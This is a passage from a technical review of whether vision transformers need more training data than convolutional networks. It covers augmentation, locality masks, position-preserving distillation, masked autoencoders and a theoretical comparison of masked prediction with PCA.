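The ViT's best recipe beat the ResNet's by 2.2 points on the full dataset, was about level on half of it, and trailed by 13.4 points on a tenth. A good recipe therefore lowers the number of images at which a transformer catches up with a ResNet, here to around 600,000, but does not remove the dependence on data. The ViT's lead on the full dataset also depends on which model it is compared with. Touvron and colleagues' RegNetY-16GF, which has a similar number of weights to the ViT, reached 82.9% on the same images.

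### Augmentation also encodes assumptions

Flipping photographs from left to right during training teaches a network that a mirrored cat is still a cat, and random crops teach it that a cat can appear anywhere. These are assumptions about images that a person chose and added through the data, whereas a convolutional network has such assumptions built into its architecture. A transformer that succeeds with heavy augmentation has therefore not learned about images from its training set alone.

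Experiments on convolutional networks support this reading. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) separated two effects of augmentation on ResNets. Altering the images shifts the average gradient (a bias), and choosing the alterations at random adds noise (a variance). Averaging the loss over many altered copies of each image removes much of the noise without changing the shift. This improved test accuracy, so the benefit of augmentation came from the shift, and the noise was harmful.

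Augmentations also help by making the training set harder to memorise, which is useful to any flexible network. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) reports that they help even when they teach an invariance that the original images don't have.

Augmentation can also make some attention heads more local. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT with 2.4 million weights from scratch on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They measured each head's average attention distance on a scale where 0 means that every patch attends only to itself and 1 is the length of the image's diagonal. The most local head scored 0.316 with a basic training recipe and 0.008 with CutMix, colour and shape distortions, and softened labels. When they tested these ingredients separately, the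 most local head scored 0.024 or less in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it.

Their explanation is that CutMix forces the network to classify from part of an image, which favours local features. But the heads it produced were narrower than a convolution. Neighbouring patches on this 8 by 8 grid are 0.101 apart, so a head with a score of 0.024 must give at least three quarters of its attention to the patch itself. A head that averaged evenly over a 3 by 3 block would score about 0.108. So a training recipe can make some heads nearly ignore distant patches, but that is only part of what a convolution does.

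The assumptions need not come from images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a ViT briefly on data from simple algorithms such as formal grammars, which raised its ImageNet score by more than 1.7 points.

### Transformers and newborn chicks

Another way to test whether transformers need unusually large amounts of data is to compare them with animals, which learn to recognise objects from very little variety. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used an earlier experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber with a single virtual object, which rotated through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks distinguished this object from an unfamiliar one, including from 11 new viewpoints, by spending more time near the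 object they knew.

Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and moved a virtual agent around them, recording 80,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions. They trained small ViTs on these images without labels. The main training objective made the features of frames within 300 milliseconds of each other similar and the features of other frames different. They then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the two objects when they were seen from a viewpoint it had not trained on.

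The ViTs with 3, 6 and 9 layers matched or beat the chicks, and the larger ones needed no more images than the smaller ones. Results improved steadily as the number of training images rose from 1,250 to 10,000 and 80,000. A masked video model, trained to predict the hidden 90% of each clip, also matched the chicks. Convolutional networks trained on the same frames outscored the main ViT by 7.3 points and the masked model by 19.6 points. Pandey and colleagues suggest that convolution's inductive bias may explain this but note that they have not tested it.

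The study shows that a ViT can learn useful features from images of one object, without the millions of varied photographs in ImageNet. It doesn't show that a ViT can do without pretraining. Training on the frames was itself a form of pretraining, with no outside data, and the probe then learned from labelled images of both objects. Also, 80,000 frames is not a small number for such a limited environment. But chicks may not learn from little data either. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick processes about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming ten learning steps per second and half the day asleep.

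### A learned mask that lets attention imitate convolution

Researchers who think the architecture is at fault can change it. *IBiT* (Inductively Biased Image Transformer; Giri, 2025) keeps the layout of DeiT but multiplies each attention map by a learned mask that favours nearby patches.

Attention and convolution both amount to multiplying the list of patches by a square table of weights, with one row per output and one column per input. For 196 patches, the table is 196 by 196. In a convolution with a 3 by 3 filter, each row holds the nine filter weights in the columns for the patch and its neighbours, and zeros everywhere else.

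An attention head has trouble producing such a table. It builds its scores by multiplying queries by keys, and a product of this kind has a rank no higher than the length of a query vector. The rank of a table is the number of rows that are independent of each other. DeiT's heads have queries of length 64, while a convolution's table generally has a rank of 196, since each row has its weights in different places. (The softmax that follows can raise the rank, so this is an obstacle and not a proof of impossibility.)

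Giri's solution uses the regularity of the table. If the patches on the 14 by 14 grid are numbered row by row from 0, the 3 by 3 neighbourhood of patch 50 consists of patches 35, 36, 37, 49, 50, 51, 63, 64 and 65. For patch 51, every number is one higher. Shifting each row of the table back by its own row number therefore puts every patch's neighbours in the same nine columns, apart from complications at the image's edges. A table with only nine non-zero columns has a rank of at most nine, so a product of two small matrices can represent it.

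The mask therefore works as follows:

1. IBiT stores two learned matrices, A and B, each of 196 by 9 numbers. Together they hold 3,528 weights, compared with 38,416 for a full table.
2. It multiplies A by the transpose of B to get a table of 196 by 196.
3. It shifts each row forward again, so that the large values return to the columns of the nearby patches.
4. It multiplies this mask, entry by entry, by the table of attention scores from the queries and keys, then rescales the result and applies it to the values.

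Before the main training, Giri fits A and B to a Gaussian pattern, with the greatest weight at the patch itself and less weight at greater distances. The network starts with a preference for nearby patches but can change it, so the mask is a soft inductive bias. Because the mask multiplies the attention score, it also multiplies the gradient of that score, so links between nearby patches change faster than links between distant ones. After training, the masks in the early layers were still strongly local, while those in later layers had lost more of the initial pattern.

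IBiT, with six million weights, reached 74.2% accuracy after 300 passes through ImageNet. A DeiT of the same size has a published accuracy of 72.2% and scored 71.5% in Giri's reproduction. ConViT, an earlier design that adds a preference for nearby positions in a different way, scored 73.1%.

The mask may not account for most of this gain. Giri also removed CutMix from IBiT's training, arguing that it hinders the learning of inductive biases, and the listed settings don't include mixup either. With CutMix restored, IBiT scored 72.2%, only 0.7 points above the reproduced DeiT. Giri did not report a DeiT trained without CutMix, which is needed to separate the mask's effect from that of the training recipe. The claim about CutMix also seems to conflict with Santiago Toledo and Martínez's finding that CutMix makes attention more local, although they measured attention on a much smaller dataset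 and Giri measured accuracy.

### Locality from space-filling curves

Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*, add a similar mask, VIOLIN, with far fewer learned parameters. The mask uses a space-filling curve, a path that visits every patch of an image once. For patches at positions i and j on the path, it multiplies the attention score between them by γ^|i − j|, where γ is a learned number between 0 and 1.

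A single path distorts the distances between patches. In the usual row-by-row order, the patch to the right is one step away and the patch below is 14 steps away. With γ = 0.9, their scores are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.23, although both patches are direct neighbours. VIOLIN therefore averages the masks from eight paths, which are four different curves through the grid and the same four with rows and columns swapped. Each attention head learns its own γ for each path. This adds about 1,300 weights to the 86 million in a ViT-Base.

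The gain on ImageNet from random weights was modest. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.0% for a DeiT with 5 million weights, and from 79.8% to 80.7% for one with 22 million. Candogan and colleagues also replaced the class token in these models with an average over the patches and used the published DeiT figures as baselines, so the mask may not account for all of the difference. In a harder test, they made every pixel in CIFAR-100 images a separate token, which removes the locality that patches provide. The mask raised accuracy in that test from 60.8% to 68.0%.

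The largest gain, 8.7 points, came on the VTAB tasks that involve spatial structure, such as counting objects or estimating depth. But those models were already pretrained on ImageNet, and Candogan and colleagues added the mask only for fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that an assumption about locality remains useful after pretraining, but little evidence on whether it can replace pretraining.

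The kind of locality made little difference. On the same spatial tasks, a pretrained DeiT-Base scored 57.0% unmodified and 61.9% with VIOLIN. A single curve gave 61.6%, as did the relative position scores from Swin, another vision transformer. Adding convolutions between the attention layers gave 61.5%. Candogan and colleagues credit the use of several curves, but one curve gave nearly all of the gain.

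*Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (2026) changes the input instead. It describes the image as a sum of fixed patterns and uses their coefficients as tokens, so the network doesn't have to learn how to encode patches. It reports matching or outperforming other models on small medical datasets.

### Distillation that preserves positions

A convolutional teacher can also pass on its assumptions without any change to the finished transformer. DeiT's student learns only the predicted class from its teacher, whereas the student in Choi, Park and Cho's *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) learns from the teacher's internal features, position by position. They argue that locality and translation equivariance concern where features are, so a method that averages features over the image, or compares only final predictions, loses that information.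 A convolutional student can rebuild it with its own filters, but a transformer has no way to do so.

Choi and colleagues' method, iBKD, puts the student's tokens back on a two-dimensional grid and combines the outputs of all its layers with learned weights. Each position on the student's grid then attends to the teacher's grid. The training loss includes the squared difference between student and teacher features at each position, before and after this attention step. After training, they discard the teacher and the extra module, which leaves an ordinary ViT.

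The teacher was a 56-layer ResNet, a small convolutional network trained from scratch on the same small dataset. The main student was the smallest DeiT. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Training images | Plain ViT | ResNet-56 teacher | ViT after iBKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 50,000 | 65.08 | 70.43 | 82.42 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 5,994 | 17.69 | 36.40 | 48.36 |
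| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 4,021 | 82.00 | 77.20 | 86.35 |
| Flowers-102 | 2,040 | 50.06 | 66.33 | 70.31 |

On 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a fifth of the training set, the plain ViT fell to 31.03% and the distilled one to 67.62%. The strongest earlier method, which also matches features position by position, scored 64.82% on this subset and 81.98% on the full set. So iBKD's lead over that method is small on the full dataset and grows as images become scarce. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 images and a larger teacher, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 48.93% to 70.89%.

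Methods that discard positions did much worse with the same teacher and student. Copying the teacher's output probabilities raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to only 69.10% and slightly lowered Flowers-102 accuracy, to 48.95%. A more direct test changed iBKD only by shuffling the positions of the teacher's features, using one fixed shuffle for all images. CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 82.42% to 68.36%, so about four fifths of the gain depended on the features being in the right positions. This is the best evidence in these studies that the student benefits from the teacher's spatial structure and not simply from extra supervision.

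### The gap that remains

Any estimate of the gap depends on how well the convolutional network was trained. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) compared ten methods designed for small datasets with a standard classifier on five datasets, tuning every method and the classifier separately for each dataset. Tuning alone raised the standard classifier's score by about 13 points over common default settings. The tuned settings included batches as small as eight images, with much lower learning rates and much stronger weight decay than the defaults. Only one of the ten specialised methods clearly beat the tuned classifier. Brigato and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent progress in the field came from comparisons with badly tuned baselines.

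In iBKD's distillation experiments, the student beat its ResNet-56 teacher on CIFAR-100 by 12 points, but the teacher was small and received images at 32 by 32 pixels, while the student received them at 224 by 224. At the teacher's resolution, the bird photographs lose much of the detail that separates one species from another. The student's score shows how much a transformer can gain from a weak convolutional teacher, but not that the student would beat a strong convolutional network trained with equal care.

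With 50,000 training images, a transformer trained from scratch can come close to a convolutional network. Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT-Base from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and got 97.5%, against 98.0% for RegNetY-16GF. With the distillation token, DeiT reached 98.5%. Training took up to 7,200 passes through the data, and the plain transformer still made a quarter more errors than RegNetY. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, the smallest DeiT trailed even the small ResNet-56 by five points. *Bridging the Gap Between Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks on Small Datasets* (2022) reports 85.68% on CIFAR-100 from scratch and concludes that its design eliminates the gap, but that design adds convolutions to the patch embedding and to the small networks between attention layers.

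With a few thousand training images, the plain transformer scored 16 points lower than the same ResNet-56 on the flowers and 19 points lower on the birds, despite the ResNet's low resolution. On the tissue images, however, the transformer was five points ahead. These figures are only a rough guide because they compare one small transformer with one small convolutional network, and a better-tuned convolutional network would probably widen the gap. Convolutional networks remain common in fields that lack large labelled datasets, such as medical diagnosis and factory inspection, according to *X-Distill* (2026).

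This view is harder to defend when transformers trained from scratch are compared with pretrained ones. Steiner and colleagues searched widely for a good recipe for training ViT-Base from scratch on two datasets. On about 3,000 photographs of cats and dogs, it came nowhere near the accuracy of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, however long it trained. On about 30,000 satellite images, a search using a hundred times more computation came close to the pretrained model's accuracy but never reached it, even though ImageNet-21k has few pictures that resemble satellite images.

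## The view that masked reconstruction supplies the missing assumptions

Strong training recipes, locality masks and convolutional teachers all give a transformer knowledge about images that a person or another network already had. Masked reconstruction is meant to get that knowledge from unlabelled images. Its supporters argue that a network can learn from such images whatever structure its architecture doesn't assume, and then needs the scarce labels only to name features it has already found.

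To fill in the hidden patches of a cat photograph well, a network has to learn which patches are neighbours, that fur continues from one patch to the next, and that a head with one ear usually has another. This training requires no labels. If the features it learns distinguish cats from lorries, a few labelled examples may be enough to show which group is called "cat".

The hidden patches also give the network much more to predict than a label does. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits of information. With three quarters of a ViT's patches hidden, one photograph supplies 112,896 pixel values to predict. But many of these values have little to do with what the picture shows, and a network could guess many others by continuing the colours of nearby patches. The argument therefore works only if learning to fill in the gaps teaches the network something useful for the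 labelled task.

### From denoising autoencoders to BERT

The idea is older than transformers. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a hidden vector and then tries to rebuild the input from that vector. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, set a random fraction of the input values to zero and trained the network to output the undamaged original. If x̃ is the damaged version of an image x, the network computes

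y = s(Wx̃ + b) and z = s(W′y + b′),

where s squashes each value to between 0 and 1, and training brings z as close as possible to x. They reasoned that the regularities in an image involve many pixels at once, so a network should be able to recover them from only some of the pixels, much as people recognise objects that are partly out of sight.

They trained three such layers, each on the output of the one before, and then fine-tuned the whole network with labels. Their tests included variations on handwritten digits with 10,000 training images each. On the hardest, rotated digits over photographic backgrounds, the error was 44.5%, compared with 51.9% after pretraining with ordinary autoencoders. On rotated digits with plain backgrounds, damaging the input made no difference.

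These networks were fully connected, and the method used no knowledge of how pixels are arranged, but the first layer still learned some of that arrangement. When Vincent and colleagues trained it on undamaged digits, many of its filters were an almost uniform grey. More of the filters picked out blobs and pen strokes when they set a quarter or half of the pixels to zero. Pretraining used the same training images as the labelled task, so this was an early case of self-pretraining.

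BERT made the approach standard for text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a transformer on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. A special marker replaced 80% of the chosen tokens, random tokens replaced another 10%, and the last 10% stayed unchanged. They used this mixture because the marker never appears during fine-tuning. Unlike a denoising autoencoder, BERT predicts only the chosen tokens, not the whole input. Fine-tuning adds a single output layer for each new task.

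BERT-Base had a larger advantage over OpenAI's first GPT on a task with few labels than on a similar task with many. The smallest task in the BERT paper's main comparison has about 2,500 labelled examples and tests whether one sentence follows logically from another. BERT-Base scored 66.4% on it, while GPT, a transformer of nearly identical design pretrained to predict the next word, scored 56.0%. On the similar task, which has 392,000 examples, the scores were 84.6% and 82.1%. Both models were pretrained, so these scores compare two kinds of pretraining. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage comes after another in a text, which may have helped on these tasks.

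BERT-Large, which has three times as many weights as BERT-Base, scored 70.1% on the task with 2,500 examples. With pretraining, the larger network did better than BERT-Base even on this very small labelled set, whereas ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base after training on ImageNet alone.

### The first test on ViT

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried BERT's method on ViT when they introduced the model. They selected half of the patches for corruption and, as in BERT, replaced some with a marker, replaced others with random substitutes and left the rest unchanged. They then trained a ViT-Base to predict the average colour of each selected patch from a palette of 512 colours. Pretraining ran for a million steps, or about 14 passes through JFT, without its labels.

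After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network reached 79.9% accuracy, two points better than training from scratch and four points worse than pretraining with labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found similar gains when they pretrained on ImageNet alone, and little improvement after the first 100,000 pretraining steps, so the method did not depend on an enormous dataset.

The two-point gain was modest. The DeiT training recipe later reached 83.1% with the same architecture and resolution, without pretraining. This suggests that a better training recipe helped more than learning to fill in missing patches, at least when the model predicted only an average colour.

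He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, gave three reasons why masked reconstruction had worked much better for text than for images. The first, which ViT had removed, was that convolutional networks had no convenient place for a marker that stands for missing input. The second was that neighbouring patches resemble each other so closely that a network can often fill in a missing one without recognising any object. The third was that the pixel values in a missing patch carry less meaning than a missing word. To address the two remaining problems, they hid far more of the image and used a separate decoder to predict the pixels.

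### How a masked autoencoder processes one photograph

Their method, the masked autoencoder or MAE, handles a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as follows.

1. It cuts the photograph into 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. It turns each patch into a token and adds a vector that encodes the patch's position.
2. It shuffles the tokens at random, keeps the first 49 and drops the other 147, or 75%. It draws a new shuffle each time it uses the photograph.
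3. The encoder, an ordinary ViT, processes the 49 remaining tokens and nothing else. In the main experiments it is a ViT-Large with 24 layers.
4. To the encoder's 49 outputs, MAE adds 147 copies of one learned vector, called the mask token. It puts all 196 tokens back in their original order and adds position vectors again.
5. The decoder, a smaller transformer with 8 layers, processes the full list and outputs 768 numbers for every patch.
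6. The training loss compares these numbers with the true pixel values, but only for the 147 hidden patches.

In symbols, the loss for one photograph is

loss = 1/(147 × 768) · Σ (p̂(i, k) − p(i, k))²,

where the sum runs over the hidden patches i and the 768 values k in each, p is the true value and p̂ is the prediction. In one variant, p is first normalised: MAE subtracts the patch's own mean from each value and divides by the patch's standard deviation.

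After pretraining, He and colleagues discard the decoder and add a classification layer to the encoder. They then fine-tune the encoder on labelled photographs with all 196 patches present.

Step 4 shows why this task gives a transformer more reason to learn spatial structure than classification does. All 147 mask tokens start as the same vector, and attention treats identical tokens identically, so without position vectors the decoder would predict the same patch for every gap. To do better, it has to relate each position to the others. Classification requires much less of this, since a ViT without position embeddings lost only about three points in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' five-image test. Some of what the network learns about positions is presumably lost when the decoder is discarded, but the encoder has to supply features from which the decoder can predict patches elsewhere in the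 image.

### Why the encoder skips the hidden patches

BERT passes its markers through the whole network, whereas MAE leaves the hidden patches out of the encoder. In a ViT-Large, going from 196 tokens to 49 cuts the encoder's computation to slightly less than a quarter. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so the number of pairs falls to a sixteenth, from 38,416 to 2,401. The rest of the computation, about 97% of the total with all 196 tokens, multiplies each token by weight matrices, so it falls only to a quarter.

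The decoder still processes all 196 tokens, but each takes only 9% of the computation it would take in the encoder. If processing one token in the encoder counts as one unit, a photograph takes about 49 units in the encoder and 18 in the decoder, or 67 in total. Processing the mask tokens in the encoder as well would raise the total to 196 + 18 = 214 units, or 3.2 times as much. He and colleagues calculated 3.3 times. On their hardware, 800 passes through ImageNet took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.4 hours when the encoder also processed mask tokens.

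The saving also makes long pretraining practical, and fine-tuned accuracy kept rising up to 1,600 passes, the longest run tested.

### The ImageNet result

In their main test, He and colleagues pretrained a ViT-Large on ImageNet's training photographs without labels, then fine-tuned it on the same photographs with labels. The network reached 82.5% accuracy when trained from scratch and 84.9% after 800 passes of masked pretraining, or 85.4% when the pretraining targets were normalised pixel values. Fine-tuning took 50 passes, compared with 200 for training from scratch.

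The baseline was strong. It was trained with mixup, CutMix, stochastic depth, heavy weight decay and weight averaging, and it scored six points higher than the 76.5% that Dosovitskiy and colleagues got from ViT-Large trained on ImageNet alone. Fine-tuning also used mixup and CutMix, so masked pretraining added something that this kind of recipe did not provide.

The gain was larger for larger networks. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after 1,600 passes of pretraining with normalised targets. (The from-scratch figure for ViT-Large is 82.6% here and 82.5% in the main test.)

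| Network | Weights | From scratch | After masked pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86M | 82.3 | 83.6 | 1.3 |
| ViT-Large | 304M | 82.6 | 85.9 | 3.3 |
| ViT-Huge | 632M | 83.1 | 86.9 | 3.8 |

A network with seven times as many weights as ViT-Base scored only 0.8 points higher when both were trained from scratch, but 3.3 points higher when both were pretrained. This is what one would expect if pretraining ruled out some of the wrong patterns that large networks can fit. The pretrained ViT-Base scored about the same as the 83.4% reached by a DeiT-Base that had learned from a convolutional teacher. This fits the idea that pretraining and a teacher supply similar knowledge, though the similar scores could have different causes.

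Pretraining depended little on the assumptions that people build into data augmentation. He and colleagues normally used only random crops and flips during pretraining. When they removed even those and used the same central crop every time, fine-tuned accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.0%. The random masks themselves provide variety, because they hide different parts of the same photograph on every pass.

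Pretraining without labels also did better than pretraining with them, the opposite of the earlier ViT result. On COCO, a standard test of object detection, a ViT-Large pretrained as a masked autoencoder scored 53.3, while one pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs with their labels scored 49.3. The two results don't directly conflict, however, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues used far larger collections for their labelled pretraining.

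The ImageNet comparison doesn't equalise computation. By the arithmetic above, 800 passes of masked pretraining take about as much computation as 270 ordinary passes. With 50 passes of fine-tuning, the total is about 1.6 times that of the from-scratch run, and a longer from-scratch run might have closed part of the gap.

He and colleagues fine-tuned on all 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs, nearly 1,300 per class, which is not a small dataset. Their result shows that a large transformer can learn more from a large labelled dataset if it first learns to fill in masked parts of the same images. It does not show how much pretraining would help a hospital with 50,000 scans and 500 labels, and it is even less informative for a hospital with only 500 scans.

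An improvement from masked pretraining does not show that the network gained locality and weight sharing. Pretraining might help in some other way, such as by giving the weights a better starting point for optimisation. One test is to pretrain a convolutional network in the same way. If masked pretraining mainly supplies assumptions that convolution already has, the convolutional network should gain less from it than the transformer does.

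### Do labels only attach names?

The claim that labels merely name features already found can be tested with a linear probe, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged and so uses labels for little more than naming them. The ViT-Large pretrained by He and colleagues scored 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% with fine-tuning, so using labels to change the features added more than 11 points.

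Much of that change happened near the output. Fine-tuning only the last of the 24 layers raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and fine-tuning four to six layers came close to the full result. So the pretrained network already contained most of the information, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use.

Joint-embedding methods, which train a network to give matching features to different views of the same image, showed the opposite pattern. With a ViT-Large, one such method, MoCo v3, reached 77.6% accuracy on a linear probe, compared with 75.8% for the best masked autoencoder. But it did worse than the masked autoencoder once He and colleagues fine-tuned one or more layers. They concluded that masked pretraining produces strong nonlinear features. This is a weakness when labels are scarce, because any layers that need adjusting must be trained on those few labels.

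### Masked prediction in 2025 and 2026

Recent image models mostly train on millions or billions of unlabelled images, so they are more relevant to having few labels but plentiful images than to having few images. When unlabelled images are plentiful, the difference between linear probes and fine-tuning still affects how people use masked autoencoders. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the joint-embedding method DINO and its successors as the usual choice for ready-made features, and masked autoencoders as a common source of starting weights for models that need fine-tuning anyway.

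The DINO family now also uses masked prediction. DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's own. Later versions hide some of the student's patches and train it to predict the teacher's output at those positions, while the teacher receives the whole picture. The student therefore predicts learned features instead of pixels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this combination up to a network with 7 billion weights. An object detector that used its features without fine-tuning scored 66.1 on COCO, above earlier specialised systems.

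A controlled comparison shows more clearly how much the masked objective contributes. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of four sizes on ImageNet, with and without the masked objective, and kept the other settings the same within each size. The masked objective improved classification, segmentation and detection at every size. But it made the two smaller networks worse at following objects through a video, and a linear decoder could recover less colour and texture from the last layer of the two larger ones. Predicting learned features seems to lead networks to encode what a region is more than exactly how it looks.

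Pixel prediction has improved too, but this required changes to the method as well as more data. Yang and colleagues collected 2 billion web images and trained the original masked autoencoder on them. When they classified each ImageNet photograph by the labels of the photographs with the most similar features, accuracy was only 37.9%. Using a deeper decoder, larger masked blocks and several class tokens raised accuracy to 59.5% on the same images.

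The final model, Pixio, beat DINOv3 at estimating depth in indoor photographs from frozen features, with an error of 0.268 against 0.320. It had a quarter fewer weights than the DINOv3 version tested. Pixio trailed DINOv3 on an ImageNet linear probe, and fine-tuning the last layer narrowed the gap, much as in He and colleagues' experiments four years earlier. Part of the difference on ImageNet arose because DINOv3's pretraining data included ImageNet's own images, repeated until they made up a tenth of the total.

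Other groups have changed what the network predicts. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, train their network to predict the outlines of objects as well as learned features. Their 1-billion-weight model estimated indoor depth more accurately than the 7-billion-weight DINOv3.

*Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) describes masked prediction as the leading approach in video. Some of these models reconstruct hidden pixels, while the V-JEPA family predicts the features of hidden regions. *CascadeJEPA* (2026) reports that a version of V-JEPA 2 predicts the effects of actions, for planning a robot's movements. It also finds that V-JEPA models generally capture three-dimensional shape less well than joint-embedding methods that make different views agree.

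## Why predicting hidden parts can teach more than copying the input

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) argues that the features a network needs to rebuild an ordinary photograph are largely different from those it needs to recognise what the photograph shows. The paper mainly criticises the plain autoencoder, which copies the whole image through a narrow layer. Hiding part of the image changes the task, and later theory explains how.

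### High-variance detail

The simplest autoencoder is linear. It reduces each image to K numbers, each a weighted sum of the pixels, and rebuilds the image from them. To minimize the squared error, it has to keep the K weighted sums that vary most across the dataset. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, chooses the same ones. Broad patterns such as background brightness vary a lot. The outline of an ear, which may distinguish a cat from a fox, covers few pixels and adds little variance, so the autoencoder may lose it.

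Balestriero and LeCun filtered the photographs of Tiny-ImageNet in two ways and trained a small ResNet on each version. The network reached 45% test accuracy when the images kept only the highest-variance directions, which explain 90% of the variance in the pixels, and 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20%. This mismatch between the directions that explain the most variance and those most useful for classification was mild for images without backgrounds, such as digits, and grew with cluttered backgrounds, more classes and higher resolution.

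Training also learns the useful directions last, because the variance of natural images falls off exponentially from one direction to the next and gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first. This may be why masked autoencoders benefit from such long pretraining. Reconstruction error is also a poor indicator of whether a network has learned the useful directions. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy could vary from 50% to almost 90%.

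They don't conclude that all reconstruction is useless, because some kinds of damage to the input can change which directions a network keeps. They proved that adding Gaussian noise to the input of a linear autoencoder makes no difference to the later task, since the noise adds equal variance in every direction and leaves the ranking of those directions unchanged. Masking can change the ranking, and in their calculations it aligned reconstruction better with classification on CIFAR-100 but mostly did harm on a set of handwritten digits. Vincent and colleagues' digit experiments in 2008 had shown a similar dependence on the background.

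### What masking rewards

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, worked out how masking changes the ranking in a small autoencoder with one hidden unit. The autoencoder multiplies the input by a weight vector to get a single number, then multiplies that number by the same vector to rebuild the input. The weight vector has a unit-length direction r and a scale Q. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the data. Its entry (i, j) measures how much coordinates i and j vary together, and its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate.

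When the autoencoder receives and reproduces the whole input, the average loss, apart from a constant, is

Q² · rᵀΣr − 2Q · rᵀΣr.

The second term is the reward for choosing direction r. It equals the total variance along r, so the best direction is the one with the greatest variance, as in PCA.

Now hide each coordinate with probability ρ and score only the hidden ones. The loss becomes

Q² · H(r) − 2Q · ρ(1 − ρ) · rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r,

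where diag Σ keeps only the diagonal of Σ. The factor ρ(1 − ρ) is the probability that one coordinate is hidden while another is visible. The diagonal drops out because a hidden coordinate can't help to predict itself, so only correlations between different coordinates earn a reward.

An example with three coordinates shows the effect. The first two are copies of one signal with variance 1, and the third is independent noise with variance 9:

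Σ = [1 1 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 9].

The table compares three directions at a masking ratio of 0.75. The last column shows how far the masked loss falls when Q is optimal.

| Direction r | Reward for copying | Reward for masked prediction | Fall in masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, (0, 0, 1) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal only, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| All three equally, (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 4.33 | 0.125 | 0.033 |

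An autoencoder trained to copy its input keeps the noise, because the noise accounts for 9 of the 11 units of variance. Training it to predict masked parts makes it keep the signal instead, because the noise can't be predicted from the visible parts.

The third row shows the effect of the penalty term, H(r). Spreading the weights over all three coordinates gives two thirds of the reward that the signal direction gives, but it lowers the loss by less than a tenth as much. Whenever the third coordinate is visible, it adds noise to the predictions of the other two, and H(r) penalizes this. Masking therefore discourages the network from using noisy inputs as well as from reproducing them.

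Even the best direction lowers the masked loss only from 8.25 to 7.875, because most of the variance in the hidden parts is unpredictable. So a masked autoencoder can learn the right features even if its reconstructions stay poor.

The example favours masking because its noise is independent of everything else, but much of the useless variance in a photograph can be predicted from the rest of the image. A network can easily predict one patch of sky from the next, so masking still rewards it for learning the colour of the sky, which may matter little for classification. This is a likely reason why the benefit of masking depends on the dataset and on the size and shape of what is hidden.

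### A theorem against PCA

Medina Moreira and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about data with many coordinates. Each example consists of one shared feature, spread thinly over all d coordinates, plus independent noise whose variance differs between coordinates. The autoencoder is given neither the feature nor the noise variances. Once the number of examples n exceeds some fixed multiple of d, every best solution of the masked objective with fresh masks points partly along the shared feature. On the same data, PCA, and hence a linear autoencoder that copies its input, finds a direction whose overlap with the feature shrinks to zero as d grows, however large the ratio n/d is.

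PCA fails most clearly when the noise variances have no upper limit. As the number of coordinates grows, the largest noise variance grows too, and eventually the direction of greatest variance aligns with the noisiest coordinate. Even with limited variances, PCA can fail if the feature is too weak to stand out above the noisiest coordinates.

The guarantee is loose. For noise variances between 0.25 and 2.5, one version of the proof requires about 31,000 examples per coordinate to guarantee a cosine of only 0.02 between the learned direction and the true one. In simulations with the same noise and 2,000 coordinates, eight examples per coordinate were enough to recover the feature.

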